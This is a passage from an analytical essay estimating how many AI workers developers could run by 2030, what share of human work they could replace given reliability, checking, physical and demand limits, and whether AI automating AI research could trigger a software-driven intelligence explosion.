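MacAskill and Moorhouse might answer that the number of AI workers understates the gain, because developers can use better training to make models smarter instead of cheaper. As an example of quality beating quantity, they mention the chess game that Garry Kasparov won in 1999 against a "world" team of tens of thousands of people advised by four strong players. This is a good reason to think that fewer but better AI researchers could achieve more. But to the extent that a developer uses an improvement in training to make its AI workers smarter, the improvement doesn't also give it more of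 them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's broader conclusion holds even at a much lower growth rate. The number of human researchers grows about 4 per cent a year, so even if the number of AI researchers grew only fivefold a year, they would soon far outnumber the humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine 100,000 expert-level AI researchers multiplying until they outnumber the world's 8 billion people. That would take three and a half years if their number grew 25-fold a year, and five and a half if it grew 7.9-fold.

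### AI 2027's forecast and what has happened since

AI 2027's compute forecast, which Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025, estimates the AI workforce directly from a company's chips and memory. Its headline figure is the 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed mentioned earlier, which run on 6 per cent of the leading developer's chips. The forecast's table for the last quarter of 2027 lists fewer copies, 600,000, each writing 430 tokens a second.

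The forecast implies fewer tokens than its headline suggests. The copies in the table would write about 22 trillion tokens a day, and those in the headline about 58 trillion. OpenAI was probably writing about 19 trillion a day in 2025. At 2.7 million tokens a day per worker, the two versions equal only 8 million and 21 million workers. The forecast's workforce is formidable because it assumes the copies will be superintelligent by then and waste few tokens, and because the company would still have the other 94 per cent of its chips to use.

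Dean calculated how many copies of a model a chip could run from the chip's memory capacity. He considered a future chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, running a model that takes up 5 terabytes. He left 11 terabytes for caches and assumed that each copy needed 25 gigabytes for a context of 20,000 tokens. That gives 440 copies on a chip, each writing 45 tokens a second. Agents on long coding tasks often have contexts five times as long, which would cut the number to 88. But the forecast assumes a cache almost 40 times larger per token than Kimi K2.6's, so compressing the cache could more than make up for the longer contexts.

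The inputs for computing power have held up well so far:

| | Forecast in April 2025 | Later estimate or plan |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Leading developer's average in 2025 | 1 million | 0.9 million |
| Leading developer's average in 2026 | 4 million | 3.1 to 3.8 million |
| Leading developer's spending on computing in 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
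| The same in 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| World spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Leading developer's power at the end of 2027 | 10 GW | "Low double-digit" GW |

The later figures for the leading developer are OpenAI's, and the averages assume steady growth between Epoch AI's year-end estimates. Spending has exceeded the forecast while OpenAI's computing power has been close to it or slightly below, so each dollar seems to have bought less computing power than Dean expected. The world's stock may now be rising above the forecast, which was 40 million at the end of 2026. It would reach about 60 million by then if it tripled again, as Epoch AI expected in May.

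None of this tests the forecast's main assumption, which is about software. In the forecast, the leading developer's model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while improving from the level of a typical human researcher to far beyond the best. That depends on AI systems speeding up AI research enormously, and accurate forecasts of chip sales are very little evidence of whether they will.

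### Which assumptions move the date most

Starting from the scenario that reaches 3.6 billion workers in early 2029, we can change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Range | Date of passing 3.6 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in tokens per task | None to 3 times | Early 2029 to early 2034 | 5.1 years |
| AI workers in October 2025 | 300 million to 400,000 | Early 2027 to autumn 2030 | 3.6 years |
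| Yearly growth in efficiency | 7.5 to 1.5 times | Late 2027 to mid-2030 | 2.6 years |
| Yearly growth in computing power | 4 to 1.6 times | Mid-2028 to spring 2030 | 1.8 years |
| Share of chips running AI workers | 100 to 6 per cent | Autumn 2028 to spring 2030 | 1.5 years |

Some of these ranges are more generous than others. The range for the starting count is Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval and the range for efficiency is Tadepalli's, but the threefold growth in tokens per task is an illustration. If tokens per task grew 1.5 times a year, the date would move only one year, to early 2030.

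The starting count matters less than its 750-fold range suggests, because fast growth soon makes up for a low start. If the number of AI workers grew 6.25-fold a year, even a starting count of 400,000 would reach 3.6 billion before the end of 2030. In the slowest scenario, with growth of 2.1-fold a year, it would take until 2038.

Mistaking falling prices for efficiency gains would give much earlier dates. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, which would put the date between mid-2026 and autumn 2027.

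Whether a developer reaches 3.6 billion workers by the end of 2030 therefore depends mostly on whether efficiency improves faster than better models increase the number of tokens used per task. Starting from 7 million workers, with computing power growing 2.5 times a year, the developer needs a net efficiency gain of only 1.3 times a year to meet that date. If efficiency improves 2.5 times a year, tokens per task can grow up to 1.9 times a year before the developer misses it. Measuring the actual growth in tokens per task would require giving each new generation of models the same mix of real jobs, letting customers choose the settings they would pay for, and recording the tokens used.

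## What AI workers can replace, and whether there is work for them

A developer with 3.6 billion AI workers could not fill 3.6 billion jobs. An AI worker is a day's output on tasks that AI can do, and nearly every job includes tasks that AI can't do. If AI could do 60 per cent of what an accountant does, a developer with a hundred AI workers for every accountant in the world still could not completely replace a single accountant.

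*GATE* (2025), a model that Epoch AI built to simulate how automation would affect the economy, distinguishes two ways AI can take over more work. On the intensive margin, more AI workers become available for tasks that AI can already do. On the extensive margin, AI becomes able to do a larger share of all tasks. Buying chips or using them more efficiently adds workers, while training better models mostly widens the range of tasks. A developer has to choose between using its computing power to run more copies of its current model and using it to train a more capable one. The projections of billions of AI workers by 2030 concern only the intensive margin.

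### How the remaining tasks limit output

An AI might draw up plans for a house in a minute, but people would still need months to build it. A thousand more plans would help only a little, perhaps by including a design that needs fewer bricks. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well extra work of one kind makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is 0, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra work on one task helps somewhat but can't make up for a complete lack of another.

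Tadepalli works out what this implies for AI research, and the algebra is the same for any set of tasks that depend on each other in this way. Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and people do the rest. Compared with people working alone, even an unlimited AI workforce can raise output by a factor of at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Some of this gain comes from people moving from the automated tasks to the others. If AI takes over half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, which doubles output. The rest comes from unlimited automated work. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research, that roughly triples output again, so output can rise to at most about 6 times its original level. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, the limit is about 370 times.

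Nobody should assume that 0.61 applies to the whole economy, and the limit is very sensitive to it:

| Share of tasks automated | Limit at σ = 0 | At σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 134,000 |

The 28 per cent in the top row is roughly the share of the world's workers who do knowledge work. If AI could do all of their work but no other work, an unlimited supply of it would multiply output by between 1.4 and 2.3. That would be a very large change by historical standards, but far smaller than one might expect from billions of AI workers.

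Most of the gain also comes well before the AI workforce becomes unlimited. With half the tasks automated and σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's model gives a 4.3-fold increase in output from 10 AI workers per human and a 5.8-fold increase from 1,000, so a workforce a hundred times larger adds only about a third to output. Raising the automated share from 50 to 90 per cent, with 100 AI workers per human, would have a much larger effect, taking output from 5.5 to 68 times its original level.

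These figures assume that people can move freely to whatever work is left. GATE also includes the opposite case, in which workers whose tasks AI takes over leave the labour force for good. In Tadepalli's formula, that assumption would lower the limit at σ = 0.61 from about 6 to 3 with half the tasks automated, and from about 370 to 37 with 90 per cent automated. The truth is probably between the two cases, since an office worker can learn some physical jobs, but not all of them and not immediately.

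### Would AI eventually do the remaining tasks too?

The formula gives the limit for a fixed α, but α is rising. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) asks what happens in the long run if developers learn to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and the world's computing power keeps growing without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps customer support, is supplementary. People value it, but the economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of it.

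Restrepo's main result is that AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work. If AI did only half of it and left the rest to people, AI's half would keep growing with the supply of chips while the human half stayed the same size. The human half would become more and more valuable, until it was worth using computing power for that work too, even if AI was very inefficient at it.

After that, the limit no longer applies. Computing power and human labour add together, so doubling the number of AI workers comes close to doubling output once they do most of the work. People can still have jobs, but nobody will pay them more than it costs to have AI do the same work. If the computing needed to do an hour of an accountant's work costs $5, an accountant can earn at most $5 an hour. Wages stay above zero, but their share of total income shrinks towards zero.

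Restrepo's conclusion follows quite directly from his premises, and most of the doubt is about those premises. He assumes that computers can control whatever machines physical work requires, and that enough computing can make up for the missing human touch in jobs such as therapy, which some patients would dispute. His result describes where the economy ends up, with no date, so Tadepalli's limit could still hold quite tightly in 2030. A forecast to that date depends on how fast the automated share grows, because going from 90 to 99 per cent raises the limit far more than any plausible increase in the number of AI workers.

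### How reliably AI completes real work

A common measure of what an AI model can do is its time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR usually quotes the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate, and that horizon has doubled every four to seven months. Few employers would keep someone who failed half the time, and the horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. When METR first measured GPT-5 in August 2025, the model's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and about 25 minutes at 80 per cent.

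Newer models can do much longer tasks, but the gap between the two horizons still matters. If both horizons double every four to seven months, a gap as large as GPT-5's means that models reach 80 per cent reliability on a task 10 to 17 months after they reach 50 per cent. Even 80 per cent is low for work in which each step depends on the last. An AI that has an 80 per cent chance of getting each task right, and doesn't notice its mistakes, has about an 11 per cent chance of completing a ten-task job without an error.

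Consistency is still a problem for the newest models. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on questions that require finding and combining figures from real spreadsheets and reports. The model answered 62.5 per cent of them correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

Tests on whole projects come closer to what a buyer of AI labour would care about. The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives AI agents freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video editing and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and count the project as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5 per cent of projects and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro automated 0.8 per cent, according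 to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025). Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also ran with better supporting software, so better models may not account for all of the sixfold increase.

Other tests give higher figures, partly because they use different tasks and standards. Researchers at UC Berkeley found that agents could complete about one in four assignments from working professionals (PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*). Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, had earlier tried to automate his own job, but the attempt failed on every task. By October 2026, the best models scored 65 per cent on average (Hong,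 Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

A score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that a model could do 65 per cent of the jobs. It is the share of the marking criteria that the model met, and a report that misses a third of its requirements may be of no use to anyone. The models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee in November included the two that ranked highest on its general index of AI capabilities, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

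These percentages cover only work that people do on computers, and the researchers chose projects they could hand over as a self-contained brief, so none of the percentages is an estimate of α for the whole economy. The direction of change is clearer than the level. An estimate of what AI can replace in 2030 based on a 2.5 per cent success rate would have been badly wrong within a year.

### When people have to check the work

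While AI remains unreliable, someone has to check its work, which can limit output no matter how many AI workers there are. For example, a task might take an engineer an hour and cost $75. An AI could attempt it for $5, but the engineer would then spend 15 minutes checking the result and, if it was wrong, do the task from scratch.

| AI's success rate | Human time per task | Total cost per task |
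|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 minutes | $75 |
| 25% | 60 minutes | $80 |
| 50% | 45 minutes | $61 |
| 80% | 27 minutes | $39 |
| 99% | 16 minutes | $25 |

At a 25 per cent success rate, about what the Berkeley researchers found, the AI saves no time and costs slightly more than doing without it. At higher rates it is worth using, but even a perfect AI would leave 15 minutes of checking on every task, so each engineer could do at most four times as much work. A developer with a billion spare AI workers could not raise that limit unless buyers trusted AI to do the checking too. Quick automatic tests already make this possible for some software, but legal advice and building designs are much harder to check without an expert.

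If nobody checks AI-generated work, whoever receives it has to fix its mistakes. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University, 40 per cent said they had received poor AI-generated work in the past month that they or a colleague had to redo, Jones reports. The survey's organisers estimated the loss at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000, or $900 per worker. The estimate is based on what people remember, and it doesn't count the time that AI saved the senders.

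### Physical work

Of the 3.6 billion people in work, about 2.6 billion are not knowledge workers. They farm, build, drive, cook, clean and look after people. Many office jobs also include work away from a computer. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, points out in his One Useful Thing post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

AI can do physical work only through machines, and a count based on chips leaves those out. A robot that could do any physical job at human speed without ever stopping would work 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a forty-hour week, so replacing 2.6 billion people would take about 620 million robots. Real robots would have to stop for charging and repairs, so more would be needed. Factories would have to build these robots in addition to the chips.

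Robot-control software may be less of an obstacle than it was. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built for that purpose, in an announcement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic also showed the model using real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, and says it had no explicit training on some of the robotics tasks. These are the company's own demonstrations, and unscrewing a cap is much simpler than working on a building site. But if a general model can learn to control robots with little special training, the number of robots could become a tighter limit than the software.

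Research also depends on physical work. An AI workforce could propose a thousand new drugs a day, but laboratories would still have to make and test them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* looks at research on chips, robots and medicine, and suggests that the number of experiments people can run will usually limit the pace of automation.

### Who would use so many AI workers?

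Li and Bye estimate that frontier agents could match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, but the United States has only about 100 million knowledge workers. Even if American companies gave all of that work to AI, it might occupy only a seventh of the available hours. Li and Bye consider demand the main uncertainty and think there could be a glut of AI agents.

Delegating work to AI is already common, though it is unclear how much work people delegate. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor (Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*). Someone who no longer asks a colleague to proofread emails would count the same as someone who no longer hires programmers. Among large organisations that McKinsey surveyed in 2026, 40 per cent said they were scaling up their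 use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, which reports the McKinsey figures, also gives data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. By August 2026, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens on the service and people 1.4 trillion. Agents' use had grown 14-fold since February, and people's 2.8-fold. But more than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens were text they had already processed, which leaves at most 1.1 trillion new tokens, fewer than people's total. OpenRouter is only one service, and its customers may be unusually keen on agents. The figures are good evidence that use of agents is growing fast, but much weaker evidence that agents do five times as much work as people ask chatbots to do.

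Demand for AI labour is likely to be uneven. The research firm SemiAnalysis built its GDPx benchmark around fields where better models are most valuable, including chip design, law and financial trading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they left out fields such as government and real estate because many tasks already aren't worth the price of the most expensive model. Cheaper models could do some of that work, so demand for frontier agents may be much smaller than the total demand for AI labour.

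Adding more agents to the same problem may also be of limited use. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments and finds that groups of agents often solve problems faster than a single agent, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly as the group grows. He acknowledges that the data are thin and that better ways of dividing up work could change this pattern. If he is right, an AI workforce of billions would be much better suited to work that comes in many separate pieces, such as processing insurance claims, than to a few very hard problems.

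Organisations may also be slow to adopt AI for reasons unrelated to what it can do. In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because deployment depends on more than capability. He makes an exception for a future break in the trend, such as AI that improves itself. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that in Anthropic's most dramatic scenario for 2030, AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks and American economic growth reaches 15 per cent a year, but fewer than one in five knowledge workers is out of a job.

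On the other hand, the amount of work to do is not fixed. About 60 per cent of the jobs people had in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). GATE leaves this out, because its list of tasks never changes. Companies could also use cheap AI labour for new work that they would never pay a person to do. For example, a law firm might have AI read every local court decision in the country each morning. Such work would count towards the AI workforce without replacing anyone.

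### Comparing AI revenue with the world's wages

World output is a little over $110 trillion a year, and workers receive slightly more than half of it, so world labour income is roughly $60 trillion. Li and Bye write that leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold annually. That projection implies revenue of about $135 billion a year in October 2026, or around 0.2 per cent of labour income. At the same growth rate, revenue would pass today's labour income in mid-2030, so growth will almost certainly slow before then.

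AI's share of the work could still be well above 0.2 per cent, because an hour of AI work costs much less than an hour of human work. If all $135 billion paid for work at the $1 to $10 an hour that Denain and colleagues give for debugging with GPT-5, it would buy 13.5 to 135 billion hours, as much as 7 to 70 million full-time workers do in a year. The amount that replaces human work is probably lower, because some of the revenue pays for casual questions that nobody would have hired a person to answer.

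AI can be even cheaper on large software projects. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 could work alone for 14 hours and build a software package that would take engineers 2 to 17 weeks, using $251 of tokens (One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*). At 40 hours a week, that is 37 cents to about $3 per hour of human work. This is one successful project, so it is weak evidence of the average cost, which would include failed attempts.

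Suppose a developer sold as many hours of AI labour as the world's 3.6 billion workers supply, about 7.2 trillion a year. At $1 to $10 an hour, buyers would have to pay $7 trillion to $72 trillion a year. The upper figure is more than all the world's workers earn, because they average only about $8 an hour. AI that is far cheaper than an American engineer may therefore cost as much as a clerk in a poorer country.

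Lower prices would change this. If the cost of a given standard of work fell 13-fold a year for two years, as the average in Emberson and Roodman's data suggests, the same 7.2 trillion hours would cost $43 billion to $430 billion. At the slower rate they found for older levels of performance, the same fall would take a little over three years. A developer could then match humanity's total working hours for between a third and three times what leading developers earn now. Low revenue would therefore be weak evidence against a very large AI workforce.

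Li and Bye's own revenue check shows the same problem over a shorter period. They assume that only a fifth of the computing power in their estimate serves paying customers. At current prices, that fifth would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, while the revenue trend implies $1 trillion for the end of 2027. The difference could mean that many chips will have no paying work. But it would also close, with every agent busy, if prices fell by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3. That would take four to eight months if prices fell 13-fold a year, though prices of frontier models may fall more slowly.

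Competition is pushing prices down. IBTimes UK reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5 per cent of the cost per task. OpenAI chose the settings for the comparison, and Fable's score excluded nine of the 122 tasks, so the real difference may be smaller. Still, a seller can't keep charging close to a human wage if a rival will do the same task for a twentieth of the price.

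This affects the developers' plans to pay for their chips. According to Truthdig, Anthropic implied when it filed to go public that its potential market was worth $40 trillion a year, based mainly on what the world's knowledge workers earn. If AI did all that work for between a fifth and a hundredth of the cost, the range in Denain and colleagues' example, the sellers would receive $400 billion to $8 trillion a year. The Economist calculated that the industry will need about $3 trillion of revenue by 2030 to earn a conventional return on its investment. Developers could therefore automate most knowledge work and still disappoint their investors, because their customers would keep most of the savings.

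### A developer that keeps its AI workers for itself

A developer could also use its AI workers itself instead of selling their labour. It might have them write its software, trade in financial markets or design products to sell. However much of this work they did, it would bring in no revenue from customers paying for AI.

Mollick tried a small version of this with Fable 5.2. He told the model to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, wrote a marketing plan and proposed prices. This is impressive for a single instruction, but it doesn't guarantee that the business would find customers.

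The same difficulty would be much greater for a developer with millions of AI workers. Instead of selling AI labour, it would have to find buyers for whatever that labour produces. It would also need factories for physical products and laboratories for new medicines. Research on its own AI models is the clearest exception, because the developer uses the results itself.

The developer would also need enough income to pay for its chips. Truthdig reports that Anthropic, for example, has roughly $1 trillion of financial commitments over the next decade that it can't cancel, or about $100 billion a year on average.

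## What happens if AI workers improve AI

If a developer's AI workers found a way to do the same work with half the computing power, the developer could run twice as many of them on the same chips, and the larger workforce could then look for further efficiency gains. This feedback loop could make the workforce grow faster than the trends described so far imply, even without new chips.

Chan and colleagues call a dramatic AI-driven speed-up of AI progress an "intelligence explosion", and describe it as software-driven if it comes from better software alone. Better chips would also help, but chip factories take years to build, while a developer can put a better model to work almost immediately. They argue that once AI did all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the number of automated researchers 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in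 the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The estimate of months relies on the fastest falls in price, which overstate the gains in efficiency. If inference efficiency grows 2.5- to 3.2-fold a year, a 100-fold increase takes four to five years, unless the research speeds up.

### When the loop speeds itself up

More researchers make faster progress, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. Chan and colleagues describe these two forces with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

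dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, doubling the software's quality halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers improve it.

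If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency (A) doubles the number of AI researchers, so research effort (E) is proportional to A. The software's growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays the same if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

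In Chan and colleagues' example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, the time training efficiency has recently taken to double. Each doubling raises the growth rate by about 31 per cent, so the next one takes 76 per cent as long. The second doubling therefore takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so work that would take a year at the initial pace takes about five weeks.

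Nine doublings make a 512-fold improvement, almost exactly the growth needed to take OpenAI's AI workforce from 7 million, Epoch AI's central estimate, to 3.6 billion, the number of people in work. A developer that started with 7 million AI workers and fully automated its research could therefore match the human workforce in size in about a year and a half, without adding chips.

That timing is probably too fast for inference efficiency, which determines how many workers the chips can run. If efficiency initially improved 2.5- to 3.2-fold a year, the first doubling would take seven to nine months and all nine would take 27 to 35 months. But the example starts at today's pace of progress, and a developer that replaced a few thousand human researchers with millions of equally good AI ones would presumably start much faster.

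The result is also very sensitive to r. The table below keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and sets β to 1:

| r | Time for nine doublings | Length of the ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75 months | 14 months |
| 1.0 | 41 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.2 | 25 months | 6 weeks |
| 1.9 | 10 months | 1 day |

No laboratory could develop and test a twofold improvement in a day, so the last row is better evidence of the equation's limits than of what AI will do. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have checked the equation only against growth of a few per cent a year. They also acknowledge that it breaks down at the extreme, where it implies that unlimited researchers make unlimited progress in a finite time.

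### How good are the estimates of r?

The exponents in the example are averages of estimates from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used historical data on three areas of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the estimate is 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and for the third area the interval is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

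Researchers can estimate r roughly by comparing the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. If efficiency grew at twice the rate of research effort over a long period, r would be about 2. Research effort is hard to measure, so Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area. This count may miss people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, which would distort the estimate of r if their number grew at a different rate from the number counted.

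A more serious problem is that computing power was growing quickly over the same period. Some advances help mainly at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may therefore have depended on having more chips. If so, r would be lower for a developer with a fixed stock of chips, which is the case the loop describes. The estimates are also based on training efficiency, and nobody knows whether r is similar for inference efficiency.

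Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's main training, such as better tools for agents. They also leave out the possibility that smarter AI researchers could make discoveries that no number of ordinary ones would.

Tadepalli collects other published estimates, whose central values range from 0.83, for computer chess, to 4. Most are above 1, but the uncertainty intervals are wide, and the growth of computing power probably biases the historical estimates upwards. Ho and Whitfill themselves argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve the evidence.

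### Efficiency and capability both have to improve

In the simple equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model distinguishes efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform.

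If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress, as they would in the wider economy. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both to improve fast enough. Each has its own version of r, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates in the long run.

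For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in inference efficiency (2.5-fold, or 0.92 log points) by the yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold, or 0.86 log points), which gives 1.07. This means each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Progress would slow if each doubling made AI less than twice as efficient.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. He looks at how the human working time in METR's task set divides between short and long tasks. If AI research divides the same way, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work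 that people still do.

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. In 49 per cent of them, the returns to efficiency and capability were both above 1, so an explosion occurred. In another 37 per cent, only slow efficiency gains prevented one, and in 7 per cent only slow capability gains did. He warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely constraint, since it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations.

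The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Using only the estimate from open-weight models, 3.2-fold a year, would raise the central value for efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.36.

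This difference greatly affects the speed of progress. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of efficiency would take only about 5 per cent less time than the last. Progress would become ten times faster only after roughly 50 doublings, when efficiency would have improved about a quadrillionfold. An explosion by Tadepalli's definition could therefore look like steady progress for many years.

The capability estimate may be too optimistic because METR's tasks, unlike much research, are mostly self-contained and have a clear definition of success. Tadepalli's model also includes only the computing needed to run AI researchers, not the computing needed for their experiments.

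### Chips for experiments

AI researchers usually have to test an idea by training or running models. OpenAI had close to 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and development in 2025. If it had 3,000 human researchers, that was an average of 300 each. The 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would have to share the same chips, so each would get about an hour a day on one H100.

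Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing. Their estimates range from no substitution at all to fairly easy substitution, depending mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is not possible. Better algorithms wouldn't solve the problem, because experiments and training runs would benefit equally. An experiment that needed a hundredth of the computing of a full training run would still need a hundredth, so a fixed stock of chips could run no more experiments than before.

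Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already use very small models to predict how some methods will perform in large ones, and that more research could improve those predictions. Some software improvements need no experiments. A large AI workforce could also spend much more time deciding which experiments are worth running. But small tests may be of little use for predicting what works in the largest models, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

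The shortage probably matters less for some of the savings that enlarge an AI workforce, because researchers can test better scheduling or caching on an existing model without training a new one. As these savings run out, however, more of the gains would have to come from training smaller models that match the quality of large ones.

Researchers at OpenAI already seem to be shorter of computing power than of colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update with figures to October 2026, reports a survey that asked them what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its headcount. The choice was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that the typical researcher would miss a tenth of the team's computing power more than a tenth of its people.

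### Parallel work and long training runs

Two researchers can also have the same idea, and some problems have to be solved in order because the second question only makes sense once someone has answered the first. The economist Philip Trammell develops this point in *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026), which Chan and colleagues cite as a reason to doubt that the usual equation holds for very large numbers of researchers.

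Their example seems vulnerable to the objection. With λ at 1.40, twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with duplicated work. Tadepalli caps λ at 1. The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If r stays at 1.4, a tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17 when λ is 1, and 44 months when λ is 0.5.

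A developer could avoid some of this by running fewer, faster copies, but faster thinking does much less to shorten an experiment or a training run.

Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, every doubling from the third onwards takes less time than that, so most of the acceleration would have to happen without waiting for a full run. A developer could keep improving the same model after its main training, or use gains in training efficiency to shorten the next run. For example, if efficiency had improved sixfold, a three-month run would take two weeks at the same level of capability. But the developer would give up the better model it could have trained in three months. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

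Data could be another limit, since Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. This limit affects AI research less than most fields, because agents can make a change, measure whether it helped and learn from the result. In biology, laboratory results may take weeks.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), the economists Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven colleagues considered these limits together and asked when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without growth in human labour or in the computing power used for training. According to Chan and colleagues, the economists found that the productivity gains from AI were not yet large enough for this, though newer systems were probably approaching that point.

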